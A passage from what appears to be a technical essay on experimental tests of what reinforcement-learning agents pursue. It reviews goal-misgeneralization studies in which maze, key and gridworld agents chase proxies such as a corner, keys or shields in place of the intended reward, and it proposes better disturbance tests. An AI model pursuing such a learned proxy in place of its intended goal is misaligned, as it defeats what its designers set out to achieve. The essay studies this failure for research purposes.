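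The broken-joint trials come closest to comparing the two timings directly. In some trials the joint was disabled from the beginning, and in others it failed after ten flips. The policy adapted in both cases, but its performance stayed slightly lower when the joint failed partway through. Akkaya and colleagues offer two explanations. The policy's memory may have settled on the intact hand and become harder to revise, or the policy may just have had ten fewer flips in which to learn about the broken joint. Comparing the two groups after equal numbers of flips with the broken joint could distinguish these explanations, though the cube's position would still differ at the start of those flips.

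Their averages for speed include only the trials that reached 50 flips. If they had included every trial, the average would have improved as the trials with the most difficult physics ended early, even if no policy had adapted. Anyone who scores recovery over time faces the same problem when some agents die or get stuck after a disturbance. The failures belong in a separate count, which is how the team reported them.

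The experiment also suggests when to disturb an agent. The team trained small networks to predict properties of the simulation from the policy's memory. The networks' accuracy was close to chance at the start of a trial, but it soon rose above 80% for some properties. Within five seconds, the memory held most of the information it would eventually hold about the cube's size. In the first second, the memory would have held almost no information, so a disturbance then would have had much the same effect as a change made at reset. With a maze agent, one could train a similar predictor for the cheese's location and wait until it becomes accurate before moving anything.

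Clearing memory, changing the physics and disabling joints do not test which variable the hand controls, because they affect how the policy turns the cube but leave the cube's orientation unchanged. The team came closer to the classic test when they poked the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe while the physical robot was performing the task. The hand still completed several rotations and flips, but the team did not quantify these trials. They also saw the hand turn the wrong face by accident, and their best policies usually turned it back before continuing with the original target. In those cases the hand was recovering from a disturbance it had caused itself, and a count of how often this happened would have been useful evidence.

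### When the change comes between episodes

A disturbance can begin partway through an evaluation but at the start of an episode. The disturbances in the running-robot study, *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, include a steady push on the robot's torso and a 10% increase in gravity. Each evaluation consists of 50 episodes of 1,000 steps, and the disturbance begins with the 15th episode. For any one episode, the change therefore happens at reset, and nothing in the description of the policies suggests that they carry memory from one episode to the next.

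The study's measurements are also too slow to show a recovery. The researchers compute their statistics over windows of 300 steps, with a new window every 50 steps, so a robot that stumbled and recovered within 50 steps would have done so inside a single window. Their method detects a disturbance after a median of 42 windows, compared with 184 for a method that uses only the reward. This is a clear advantage for monitoring, but 42 windows amount to 2,100 steps, or more than two episodes.

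If an agent remembers past episodes, a change made between episodes can affect it like an unseen change made during one. Madani, Burns and colleagues (2026), in *When Remembering and Planning Are Worth It*, simulated agents that travel from home to food once a day on a grid. Barriers and food may move overnight but never during a trip. The researchers programmed the agents' strategies by hand, so they knew what each agent was trying to reach. Under one strategy, the agent remembers past days, builds a map from those memories, and plans a path to where food is likely to be. When it has no plan, it explores the cells it has visited least.

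In one experiment, the food alternated between two corners of a 15 by 15 grid. With one day of memory, the agent averaged 178 steps to reach the food, because it had a record only of yesterday's corner, which was always the wrong one. With two days, enough to capture the alternation, the average fell to 28.4. An agent with a perfect map would have needed about 15.5.

The agent with one day of memory would look like a place seeker because it keeps going to an empty corner, but both versions run the same program and plan their way to food. The important boundary for test design is the point at which the agent's memory is cleared, which may not be the start of an episode. An experimenter who wants a true reset-time change has to confirm that the reset also clears the memory.

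Nothing moves during a trip in Madani and colleagues' experiments, so they could not see how an agent reacts when the food moves after the agent has set out. They could see an agent discover an overnight change on the way, for instance by meeting a new barrier, after which the map-based strategy plans a new path. An agent can therefore discover a change mid-episode even if the change happened earlier, and it is better to measure the response from the moment of discovery.

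### Disturbing the agent after it arrives

Like CoinRun levels, the mazes in *Machine Theory of Mind* end when the agent reaches its destination, which can be any of the four objects. The record stops at contact, so it is the same whether the agent would have kept its distance to the cheese at zero or just happened to pass through that cell.

The robot hand's episodes continue after a success, but the target changes immediately. The experiment therefore shows that the policy moves the cube toward one reference state after another, but not whether it would keep the cube at any of them. To test this, the experimenter would have to leave the target unchanged after a success and then turn the cube away from it.

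In a maze, the experimenter can switch off the rule that ends the episode and leave the cheese visible in place. The experimenter first records what the agent does undisturbed for perhaps 20 steps. If the agent stays near the cheese, the experimenter moves it two cells away, waits, and repeats this from different directions. In the corridor above, an agent moved from cell 2 to cell 4 can still see the cheese and needs two steps to get back. If it returns each time, it is holding its position relative to the cheese, whereas an agent that had only run out of moves at cell 2 would stay wherever the experimenter put it. Moving the cheese along with the agent in some trials would show whether the agent returns to the cheese or to the cell.

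When an episode runs on, a step counter may exceed any value it reached in training, and a recurrent network's memory may build up over a longer episode than any it was trained on. Some agents also receive their last reward as part of the observation. *Machine Theory of Mind* describes "blind" agents that observe only their previous action and reward, and learn to go straight until they hit a wall and then turn. Giving such agents a reward on every step beside the cheese changes what they observe, so the experimenter should run the test both with and without that reward.

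The results are easier to interpret if the agent comes back to the cheese than if it doesn't. Because its training episodes ended at the cheese, the agent never had a reason to stay there or any practice at staying, so it might wander off even if it had sought the cheese all along. The experimenter can run the same displacements on a second agent, trained in episodes that continue after it reaches the cheese and give a reward for each step spent beside the cheese. If the second agent returns and the first one leaves, then an agent can hold its place beside the cheese in this maze, and the first agent has learned to reach the cheese but not to stay there.

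## Moving the goal

If an agent seeks cheese, it should take a different route when the cheese moves. Langosco and colleagues tried this with agents that had always found cheese in the same part of a maze. Mazes suit this test better than CoinRun levels because the agent sees the whole maze. In CoinRun, the coin may be off the screen when the agent passes it, but a maze agent that goes elsewhere has usually had the cheese in view the whole time.

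### Cheese in a fixed corner

Procgen's maze game generates mazes of up to 25 by 25 cells and normally puts the cheese on a random square. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a version with the cheese always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese back on random squares after training, the agent ignored it and went to the corner.

The agent still found its way through mazes it had never seen, so this was not a capability failure. It had to find the corner of each new maze. Pressing only up and right would soon have left it stuck in a dead end, and it could not aim for a fixed point on the screen because the mazes vary in size and the smaller ones fill only part of the picture. Unlike "move right" in CoinRun, the corner can serve as a reference state.

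Langosco and colleagues report where the agent went, but not whether it stayed there. An agent that reaches an empty corner can keep acting until the 500-step limit, so an experimenter could use the remaining steps to see whether it stays in the corner and returns if pushed away.

### A larger training region

An agent that always finds cheese on the same square never needs to look for it. Langosco and colleagues therefore trained more agents with the cheese placed at random within a region at the top right, with sides of 1 to 16 cells. When the region has several cells, going to the corner no longer guarantees the reward, so the agent has to respond to the cheese for at least the last few steps.

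As the region grew, the agents did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but to the researchers' surprise, they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined 15 of these agents, with regions of size 1 to 15. The two with the smallest regions never went after cheese outside the top-right 5×5 squares. Even the agent with a 15×15 region sometimes went to the corner, according to a comment by Alexander Turner, who supervised the study, on Peli Grietzer's post about its statistics.

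A 5×5 region covers all of a 5×5 maze but only 4% of a 25×25 grid, while a 15×15 region covers 36% of that grid. The agent with the 5×5 region had therefore practised finding cheese anywhere, but only in mazes so small that the cheese was never far from the corner, so it had never had to choose between the two when they were far apart.

How often the cheese is placed away from the corner in training matters, as well as how far away it is. Most training methods in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) used a mix of levels. A fixed share had the cheese anywhere in a region around the corner, and the rest had it in the corner. Agents trained on levels drawn at random from this mix did poorly when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, whatever the size of the region. Methods that used an adversary to select the training levels could raise the share with the cheese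 away from the corner, and in some cases this reduced the problem.

### A yellow gem or a red line

Moving the cheese tests whether an agent pursues an object or a place. Langosco and colleagues also tested whether an agent pursues an object's colour or its shape. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line on a random square, then put the agent in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), not counting mazes in which it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. They concluded that the agent had generalized by colour rather than shape.

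With 102 trials, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 81% to 94%. The exclusion also seems one-sided, because Langosco and colleagues don't mention excluding mazes in which the gem lay on the way to the line. In those mazes, an agent heading for the line would have touched the gem first. A one-sided exclusion could have raised the figure somewhat, but probably not enough to create so strong a preference.

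A bigger concern is that the agent may have been able to see only the gem in some of the original trials. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that shrinking the game's picture to the 64 by 64 pixels the agent receives made lines invisible about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time. They redrew the objects so that both stayed visible, used small mazes without dead ends, and still found the same preference in the first agent they trained.

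They then trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the training levels. Most of them strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many preferred the line. If we describe their goals in terms of colour and shape, these agents would seem to have switched from colour to shape.

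Ramanauskas and Şimşek have a simpler explanation. The network receives the picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow has high values in both the red and green grids, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using the green grid alone. A red line barely shows up in that grid, so the agent goes to the yellow gem instead. A green line shows up as well as the yellow one did and has the right shape, so the agent goes to the line. An agent that relies on the red grid would choose the yellow gem over a green line.

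In tests on a black background, about half the agents preferred a red line to a green one, and the rest preferred the green line. This preference accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly agents preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so which grid an agent relies on explains much of its choice between the gem and the line.

They also measured how often an agent touches an object by accident. An agent heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible second object about 20% of the time, so they counted an 80% choice rate as a full preference. That baseline applies only to their small mazes and can't be used to correct the original 89%.

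The preference for colour may not carry over to other maze agents either. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach objects in three colours and four shapes, then gave them pairs of unfamiliar objects. Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Brown and Young used the same training algorithm as Langosco and colleagues, and both teams used convolutional networks, which process a picture by combining neighbouring pixels. The objects and mazes differed, though, and Brown and Young trained each agent only once.

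An experimenter should therefore describe a candidate variable in terms of the agent's input. "Distance to the yellow object" and "distance to the nearest patch that is bright in the green grid" are equal during training. A test with a green line can distinguish them, but one with a red line can't.

### Decision squares

Most of what is known about how a maze agent responds to moved cheese comes from Mini and colleagues' study of the agent with the 5×5 training region. This agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, and the researchers wanted to know whether the maze's layout predicts where it goes.

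Procgen mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct path between any two squares. The agent starts at the bottom left. Its paths to the cheese and to the corner begin together, and the square where they split is the decision square. If the cheese lies on the way to the corner, there is no decision square, and the maze can't show what the agent seeks because an agent heading for the corner picks up the cheese anyway.

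Mini and colleagues ran the agent once in each of 10,000 random mazes. They discarded mazes without a decision square and mazes with the cheese inside the training region, which left 5,239. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these, so always predicting that outcome would be that accurate.

To do better, they used logistic regression, which estimates the probability *p* of an outcome from measured features. Here the outcome is that the agent reaches the cheese, and the equation with three features is

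log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + *b*₃*x*₃.

The *x*'s are distances in the maze, and the regression chooses the *b*'s to fit the data. A negative *b* means that the agent is less likely to reach the cheese as that distance grows. They tried 11 features, mostly distances between pairs of landmarks, which they measured either in steps along the corridors or in a straight line through the walls. Three of the features predicted the outcome individually and kept the same sign when combined with others, and all three had negative coefficients:

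| Distance | Accuracy using only this distance | Accuracy using only the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right square, straight line | 77.3% | 75.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, in steps | 75.4% | 81.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | 76.1% | 81.7% |

Together, the three distances predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy in mazes not used to fit the equation. That is nearly two-fifths fewer errors than always guessing "cheese". Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable, because the policy draws its actions at random and the agent ran only once in each maze. Repeated runs in the same mazes would show how much of the outcome is due to chance.

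The outcome in this analysis is whether the agent got the cheese, which can differ from which way it turned at the decision square. Suppose an agent always seeks the cheese but has a 2% chance at each step of making a mistake it can't recover from. It would reach cheese five steps away 90% of the time, but cheese 30 steps away only 55% of the time. Distance would then predict the outcome without affecting what the agent seeks.

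Peli Grietzer describes a check that avoids this problem. The researchers edited mazes by hand to lengthen the path from the decision square to the cheese without changing the straight-line distances. This reliably lowered the probability that the agent's first move from that square would be towards the cheese. This result is better evidence that path length affects the choice than the regression is, because the other distances stayed fixed. The evidence is informal, though, as Grietzer doesn't say how many mazes they edited.

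### Why straight-line distance is surprising

Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards: a reward *k* steps away counts for γ*ᵏ* times its full value, where γ is slightly less than 1. Suppose an agent values the cheese at *C* and the corner at *K*, and stands at a decision square *m* steps from the cheese and *n* steps from the corner. It should go to the cheese when

γ*ᵐC* > γ*ⁿK*.

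This comparison depends only on the number of steps. Two squares on either side of a wall may be next to each other on the screen but 30 steps apart on foot, and only the 30 steps would affect such an agent's choice. If cheese that looks close attracts the agent more than cheese that looks far away but takes the same number of steps to reach, then the agent isn't just weighing the fixed values of two goals against the time it takes to reach them.

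Mini and colleagues conclude that visual closeness does have this effect, but the evidence is thin. They rely on a regression in which the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese still helps to predict the outcome after accounting for the distance in steps. The two distances have a correlation of 0.886, which makes their effects hard to separate, and leaving out the straight-line distance lowers accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving it out made no difference. Attempts to change the straight-line distance by hand gave mixed results, and Grietzer describes the evidence for its influence as weak.

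The straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square is a much better predictor. Removing it lowers accuracy by 6.5 points, and it is almost unrelated to the other two distances. Its coefficient was also negative for all 13 agents with regions of size 3 to 15. Training history explains this better than a simple comparison of discounted values, since this agent had only ever earned reward from cheese near the corner. Comparing discounted values doesn't explain it because, for a given distance from the decision square to the cheese, moving the cheese closer to the corner often puts the corner closer to the agent too, which should make the corner more attractive.

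One of the researchers, commenting online as monte m, plotted how often the agent found the cheese against the cheese's offset from the corner. The agent always found the cheese when it was within the training region. Outside that region, the success rate varied with the offset, but not linearly. The researcher warns that the plot doesn't establish a cause. One reason for caution is that only large mazes can have cheese far from the corner, so some of the apparent effect of distance could be an effect of maze size. Moving the cheese within a single maze would remove that problem.

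An earlier version of the analysis had a fourth feature, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the 5×5 region. The researchers expected the agent to be less likely to get the cheese when it faced the choice far from the corner, because that is less like training. Instead, the coefficient was positive, as if greater distance made the agent more likely to get the cheese.

They now regard this as a statistical artifact. By itself, the feature predicts worse than always guessing "cheese". It becomes useful only when combined with other distances, and its sign then reverses. The decision square, the cheese and the corner form a triangle, so the length of one side limits the others, and a regression can use one distance to correct for another. But a discounting agent would produce the same sign, because a more distant corner is worth less to it. An experimenter could test between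 these explanations by lengthening the path to the corner while keeping everything about the cheese the same.

The published tables also give opposite signs for one coefficient in a regression on six features. The coefficient for the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese is 0.523 in the paper and −0.523 in Grietzer's post. The minus sign is probably correct, since both texts say that this coefficient did not change sign.

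### One relocation is not enough

If two experimenters each moved the cheese once, in different mazes drawn at random from the 5,239, there would be about a 41% chance (2 × 0.714 × 0.286) that the agent reached the cheese in exactly one of them. One experimenter might then report that the agent seeks cheese, and the other that it seeks the corner. Each conclusion would be wrong for many other mazes, even though both experimenters carried out the disturbance correctly.

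Running more trials and reporting an average would not fix this. An agent that goes to the cheese 71% of the time might choose at random in every maze, or it might always take nearby cheese and always ignore distant cheese. The second agent is far more predictable, but both have the same average.

In a better design, the experimenter moves the cheese to every open square of the same maze and records the agent's choice each time. The two paths may split at a different place after each move, so the experimenter has to find the decision square again. Because this agent has no memory, the experimenter can place it on that square and read the probability of each action, which avoids the noise of single runs. Comparing cheese squares that are the same number of steps away, but at different straight-line distances, would also give clearer evidence about visual closeness than the regression could.

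### Moving real cheese and editing the network

Mini and colleagues also tried to redirect the agent without moving any cheese. They found 11 channels about halfway through the network, each a 16×16 grid of numbers whose high values mark the location of the cheese. They took the cheese out of the maze, raised one number in one of these channels to mark a chosen square, and let the network compute its actions from the altered values. The agent often went to the marked area.

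To measure how well this worked, they took the direct path of *t* steps from the start to the target square and computed the geometric mean of the probabilities of the actions along it:

(π(*a*₀ | *s*₀) × π(*a*₁ | *s*₁) × … × π(*a*ₜ₋₁ | *s*ₜ₋₁))^(1/*t*).

Averaged over the open squares of 13×13 mazes, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. These numbers are not success rates. An agent that takes each correct step with probability 0.7 would walk a ten-step path without a wrong move only about 3% of the time, though it might still arrive after detours.

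Real cheese on the target square redirected the agent more strongly than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that other parts of the network also respond to cheese. An experimenter relying on the edits alone would have underestimated the cheese's influence on the agent's behaviour. Real cheese acts through every part of the network that responds to it, including parts nobody has found, so if the agent ignores it, the experimenter can rule out a missed channel as the cause.

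The edits also became less effective as the target moved away from the path to the top-right corner. The agent treats a false signal of cheese much as it treats real cheese, following it in some places and ignoring it in others. This suggests that failure to detect distant cheese isn't the only reason the agent ignores it.

### Several goals or one quantity

Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent has several goals and that the layout of the maze determines which one it pursues. Grietzer suggests a mechanism based on shard theory, in which different parts of the network make different moves more likely, such as moves towards the cheese or towards the corner. Each part has more influence in situations like those where its moves led to reward. This would explain why the agent is more likely to go to the cheese when it is near the corner.

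Alternatively, the agent may control a single quantity that depends on both the cheese and the corner but that nobody has identified yet. In one possibility Grietzer sketches, the agent gains some value on every step, with more for being closer to the corner, and a fixed bonus for reaching the cheese. It discounts later rewards and doesn't take into account that reaching the cheese ends the episode. Such an agent would make a short detour for cheese near the corner, but would skip cheese that kept it away from the corner for a long time. This one unchanging rule would produce both of the best-supported effects in the data. Grietzer doubts that a rule this simple would match the agent's behaviour in detail, but says it deserves a proper test.

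Brown and Young's results offer some support for a single quantity. They gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing object A over object B as

1 / (1 + *e*^−(*s*ᴀ − *s*ʙ)).

Under this model, an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Training did not require the agents in this analysis to be consistent in this way, since they only ever saw one object in the maze at a time. Yet scores that Brown and Young fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

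But they measured each preference over 100 different mazes, which averages out the effect of the layout. An agent could rank objects consistently and still choose the lower-ranked one whenever it is closer. Their agents also chose between two objects rather than between an object and a place. The scores therefore show that a maze agent's average preferences can be orderly, but they don't explain why the agent with the 5×5 region goes to the cheese in one maze and ignores it in another.

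The two readings are also hard to separate because a complicated enough formula can describe almost any pattern of choices as the pursuit of one quantity. Testing the single-quantity reading requires writing down the formula first, then using it to predict the agent's choices in new layouts. If a short formula predicts them well, describing the agent as having several goals adds little, but if the formula needs a new term for every kind of maze, several goals may be the simpler description.

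It could also help to check whether the agent's priorities change as it moves through a maze. Under Grietzer's single rule, an agent that has good reason to turn towards the cheese at the decision square has even more reason to continue a few steps later. If it regularly turned back while the cheese and the corner stayed in place, that would favour goals whose influence depends on where the agent is. Maps of the policy's action at every square can show whether this happens, unlike choices at the decision square alone.

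In some mazes the agent reaches neither the cheese nor the corner. Mini and colleagues show one in which it heads for the right-hand side and settles well below the corner. The regression counts any such run as a failure to reach the cheese, which can make it look as if the agent chose the corner. The agent was probably able to find a route to the corner, because it went there in the same maze when the researchers added a pattern to its activations meant to strengthen the pull of the top right.

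The agent could be settling at a compromise between the cheese and the corner, or it could be seeking something else. If the resting place is a compromise, it should shift when the experimenter moves the cheese, and the agent should go on to the corner when there is no cheese. If the agent stops at the same place in both cases, the experimenter needs a third candidate for its goal.

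## Adding, removing and swapping objects

Some objects in a game earn nothing by themselves but help the agent earn reward elsewhere. A key opens a lock, a shield stops a monster, and a partner who knows the way can lead the agent to the goal. Moving the goal doesn't show whether an agent pursues such an object as a means or as an end. To find out, the experimenter changes whatever makes the object useful, for instance by removing the locks and leaving the keys. An agent that collects keys only to open locks should then ignore the keys.

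If the agent keeps collecting keys, it still isn't clear what it controls. It could be restoring the number of keys it holds to some value. It could be accumulating keys, taking every one there is no matter how many it already holds. Or it could be working through the objects in an order it learned in training, whether or not they are still useful.

### More keys than chests

Langosco and colleagues adapted the Procgen maze game Heist into a keys-and-chests game. The agent picks up a key by touching it and earns reward only when it uses up a key to open a chest. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

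An agent that collects *k* keys in a maze with *c* chests can open at most min(*k*, *c*) of them. Keys were scarce in training, so each extra key let the agent open one more chest, and collecting them all made sense. In the test mazes, keys beyond the number of chests are useless.

The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it also went after the keys in its own inventory, which the game draws in the top right corner of the screen. It then spent the rest of the episode trying to collect them while one or more chests stayed closed. Langosco and colleagues describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible and sometimes visiting chests. They suggest this goal may have been easier to learn because the agent picks up keys more often than it earns reward.

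The paper doesn't report how many surplus keys the agent collected or how often it got stuck at the inventory. The surplus keys are also weaker evidence than they seem. Training discounted reward by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a 20-step detour to collect a key lowers the value of the next chest by only 2%. An agent that was after chests, but had never needed to tell a useful key from a useless one, might make the same detours. The trips to the inventory are harder to explain this way because they keep the agent from collecting the remaining chests.

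Those trips also suggest how to describe the variable in terms of the agent's input. The network receives only pixels, and a key in the inventory may look much like a key in the maze. In training, there were enough chests to use up every key, so the inventory could always empty. In a test maze with *c* chests, an agent that collects all 2*c* keys will have at least *c* of them visible in its inventory until the episode ends. The rule "go to anything that looks like a key" would have worked well in training and would explain why the agent collects surplus keys and why it makes trips to the corner.

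The agent accumulated keys, but there is no evidence from the experiment that it was restoring a particular number of them. It stopped collecting only when the maze had no more keys, and sometimes continued even then. An experimenter could remove every chest to test whether the agent collects keys even when it has no chests to use them on.

### Shields after the monsters are gone

In the Monster Gridworld of Shah and colleagues, shields are useful only while there are monsters. Each level is a 14 by 14 grid that starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. When a monster runs into an agent that holds a shield, the monster and the shield disappear. The agent can see the whole grid and how many shields it holds, so it has the information it needs to stop collecting shields when they are no longer useful.

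Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, with ten training runs for each length. They set aside the best and worst of each ten runs and tested the other eight on 100 episodes of 200 steps. The grid almost always has monsters during the first 25 steps. After that, the agents have often destroyed them all, so an agent trained on 25-step episodes has rarely been in a level without monsters.

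In the longer test episodes, the agents trained on 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than those trained on 200-step episodes. Shah and colleagues place their behaviour between always preferring shields and preferring them only while monsters are present. The agents trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes. Once the monsters were gone, both groups picked up shields at about the same rate as an agent that moves at random.

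The random agent serves as a baseline here, as the invisible coin does in CoinRun, but it is a worse one. An agent that walks from apple to apple covers more ground than one that moves at random, so it should step on more shields by accident. If it steps on only as many as the random agent, it may be avoiding them slightly. Making the shields invisible to the same agent would give a better baseline.

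Episode length could also have an effect of its own. If these agents had the same recurrent layer as Shah and colleagues' CoinRun agents, as the description of their training suggests, the 25-step agents were carrying memory from far more steps than they did in training. An experimenter could check this by starting a new episode with no monsters. If the agent still prefers shields during the first 25 steps, the longer memory can't be the cause.

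The agent destroys the monsters itself, so an agent that picks up shields quickly faces a grid without monsters sooner than a slow one. If the experimenter deleted the monsters at a fixed step instead, every agent would face the same disturbance.

Each shield destroys one monster, so an agent needs only as many shields as there are monsters left. An agent that treats shields purely as a means could therefore be controlling the number of shields held minus the number of monsters left, with zero as its reference state. Collisions during ordinary play partly test this, because each one removes one shield and one monster and so leaves the difference unchanged. After a collision, an agent that keeps the difference at zero has nothing to correct, while an agent that keeps a fixed number of shields should fetch a replacement.

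An agent that loses a shield in a collision would fetch another whether it accumulates shields or tries to keep a fixed number, so collisions can't distinguish the two. The game also limits agents to ten shields, so an agent with a target of ten would look the same as one with no target. The published averages show that shields kept accumulating after they were no longer useful, but not that any agent restored its shields to a particular number.

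### A partner that leads the wrong way

The agent that follows a partner between coloured spheres is a better candidate for restoration. Its partner knew the correct order during training but dropped out of some episodes partway through, so the agent learned to follow the partner and then to remember the order. It never earned reward for following, but training included an extra task of predicting the partner's position relative to the agent, which encouraged the network to track that position.

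In the test with a partner that took the wrong order, Shah and colleagues kept the partner present for the whole episode. They ran 100 random seeds with each kind of partner, in worlds with five spheres. With the misleading partner, the agent scored far worse than a random policy. Its observations include past reward, so it had evidence of its mistakes at every wrong sphere.

The agent's distance to its partner is the obvious candidate for the controlled variable. This distance grows each time the partner walks on, and the agent shrinks it again by moving. The disturbance therefore never stops, as with the moving target in Marken's tracking task. Unlike a count of keys, this distance also has a natural reference state, close to zero.

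But the agent could be going to the spheres its partner has just visited rather than following the partner. An experimenter could test this by having the partner walk to an empty part of the world. An agent that controls its distance to the partner should follow it there, whereas an agent that copies visits would have no sphere there to go to.

Removing the misleading partner partway through the episode would also be informative. In training, the agent went on to visit the spheres in the order it had seen. If it now repeats the wrong order with no partner in view, reducing its distance to the partner can't explain that part of its behaviour. It would be following an order it had learned within that episode.

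### Keys without locks

In the original Heist game, the agent has to reach a gem, and up to three locks can block its way. Each lock opens with a key of its own colour, and the agent has to collect the keys in the order blue, green, red. Researchers trained a small convolutional network on an unlimited supply of these levels until it succeeded almost every time. They then put the agent in a cross-shaped maze without locks, with the gem in one arm and a key in each of the other three. It took the blue key first about 93% of the time, even though it could have gone straight to the gem.

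In training, a maze with a key presumably always had a lock to open, so the agent could succeed by going to the blue key whenever one was in view, without responding to locks. The agent still prefers the blue key when the locks are removed, which shows that this preference doesn't depend on having a use for the key.

The 93% describes only which object the agent took first, so it doesn't show that the agent follows the whole sequence. An agent that prefers blue objects would do the same. The experimenter can test this by removing the blue key as well. If the agent learned the order, it should go to the green key next, even when the red key or the gem is closer.

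Changing the network's internal values provides some indirect evidence that the agent collects the keys in a particular order. When the researchers added the same constant to every value in one of the later convolutional layers, the agent took the green key first in up to 94% of trials. They suggest that the larger values resemble those from later in an episode, after the agent has collected the blue key. But when they subtracted a constant, the agent took the red key first in up to 52% of trials, which they can't firmly explain. Moving the keys themselves would be a better test because it doesn't push the network into states that never occur in play.

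If the experimenter puts the blue key back after the agent has taken it, the agent would probably go and get it again, because this network seems to have no memory. Restoring the number of blue keys in the maze to zero would produce this trip, and so would following the rule "go to the earliest object in the order that is still in view". Adding an object back therefore can't separate restoration from a learned order when the policy is memoryless and the supposed reference state is zero.

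### An opponent that stands still

In Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball. The computer opponent in the Atari version moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below. The opponent's paddle is therefore usually about level with the ball, and an agent could find the right height for its own paddle by watching either one.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, broke this link. Whenever the ball was travelling towards the agent, they overwrote the opponent's position in the game's memory so that its paddle stood still. The ball moved as before, and the opponent still chased it when it came back. They tested agents trained on ordinary Pong by six algorithms. A score is the agent's points minus the opponent's, so 19 is an easy win and −15 a heavy defeat:

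| Training algorithm | Ordinary opponent | Opponent that stands still |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

Five of the six went from winning to losing badly. The IMPALA agents scored about the same on both versions (9 and 6, with overlapping uncertainty ranges). In a study of more than 120 people, scores improved on 13 of 15 altered games, including Pong. Everyone had first practiced the original for 25 to 30 minutes, which may explain some of the improvement. Even so, it is hard to argue that the change made Pong more difficult.

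Blüml and colleagues regard the collapse as evidence that agents use the opponent's paddle to estimate the ball's height, a claim they take from earlier work. Neuwirth and Riley (2021), in *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, reached a similar view with their own version of Pong. Their agents often beat an opponent that always followed the ball, but did no better than random play against one that moved at random while the ball was travelling away from it.

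Neuwirth and Riley's agents had reason to rely on the paddle because their input was the difference between two successive frames, and a small, slow ball could disappear from it. When they trained an agent with a larger ball, it played well enough to compete with a human. That fits their explanation, though a larger ball is also easier to hit. The agents Blüml and colleagues tested have less need to use the paddle as a substitute for the ball, at least where they receive the last four frames in full.

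Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, offer a different explanation for their own Pong agent. They blurred small patches of the picture one at a time and measured how much each blur changed the policy's output. While the ball was approaching, blurring the agent's own paddle had a large effect, but blurring anything else, even the ball, had very little. They concluded that the agent exploited a predictable opponent with a precise series of actions. Such an agent would also fail against an opponent that behaves differently, even if it never used the opponent's paddle as a guide.

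Their measurement doesn't rule out that the agent was following the ball, though. They blurred only the current frame, and the agent had a recurrent policy, so the agent could have worked out the ball's path from earlier frames and remembered it. Blurring one frame would then hardly matter. A fixed series of actions is also less plausible for the agents in the table, because the test repeated their previous action at random a quarter of the time. The small timing errors from these repeats would soon have put a memorized sequence out of step with the ball.

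The scores don't show which of these explanations is right, because an agent can lose at Pong for many reasons. In another test, Blüml and colleagues took Space Invaders, where the player can shelter behind shields, and moved the shields three pixels to the right. The DQN agents' score fell by almost nine-tenths, from 4,173 to 475. This drop isn't good evidence that the agents had been pursuing the shields, because the network may just respond badly to pictures that differ slightly from those in training.

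Recordings of paddle positions would be much more informative. If the opponent stands still while the ball approaches, an agent that keeps its paddle level with the opponent's should also stop, while one that keeps level with the ball should keep moving with it. The experimenter can then compute the difference in position between the agent's paddle and the ball, and between the two paddles, and see which difference the agent brings back towards a steady value. That value needn't be zero, because good players often hit the ball off-centre.

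Pong agents very probably restore something, since they repeatedly have to bring their paddle back into line with the ball's path. The change to the opponent shows that five of the six kinds of agent depended on its usual behaviour, but not that they tracked the opponent's paddle.

In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs towards her joey while monkeys attack her and throw coconuts. She earns points for punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching the joey. Blüml and colleagues removed the monkeys and coconuts, so she could walk to the joey safely. The PPO agents' score fell from 13,525 to 0, and none of the six algorithms produced agents that scored above 100.

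Some of this loss was unavoidable because there were no monkeys left to punch, but a score of zero means that the agent also collected no fruit and never reached the joey. Blüml and colleagues argue that the agents put fighting enemies ahead of rescuing the joey. If so, they had been earning points from fights and had nothing to pursue once the enemies were gone. But an agent that gets lost when the screen looks unfamiliar would also score zero, and that would be a capability failure. Watching where the agent goes would help to distinguish these explanations. For instance, waiting where monkeys used to appear would suggest that it was still seeking fights.

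### A number that comes back

Shah and colleagues also built a gridworld where an agent does appear to hold a number steady. The agent earns a point for each tree it chops down on a 10 by 10 grid that starts with ten trees. When *n* trees are standing, and *n* is below ten, the probability that a new one appears on a given step is

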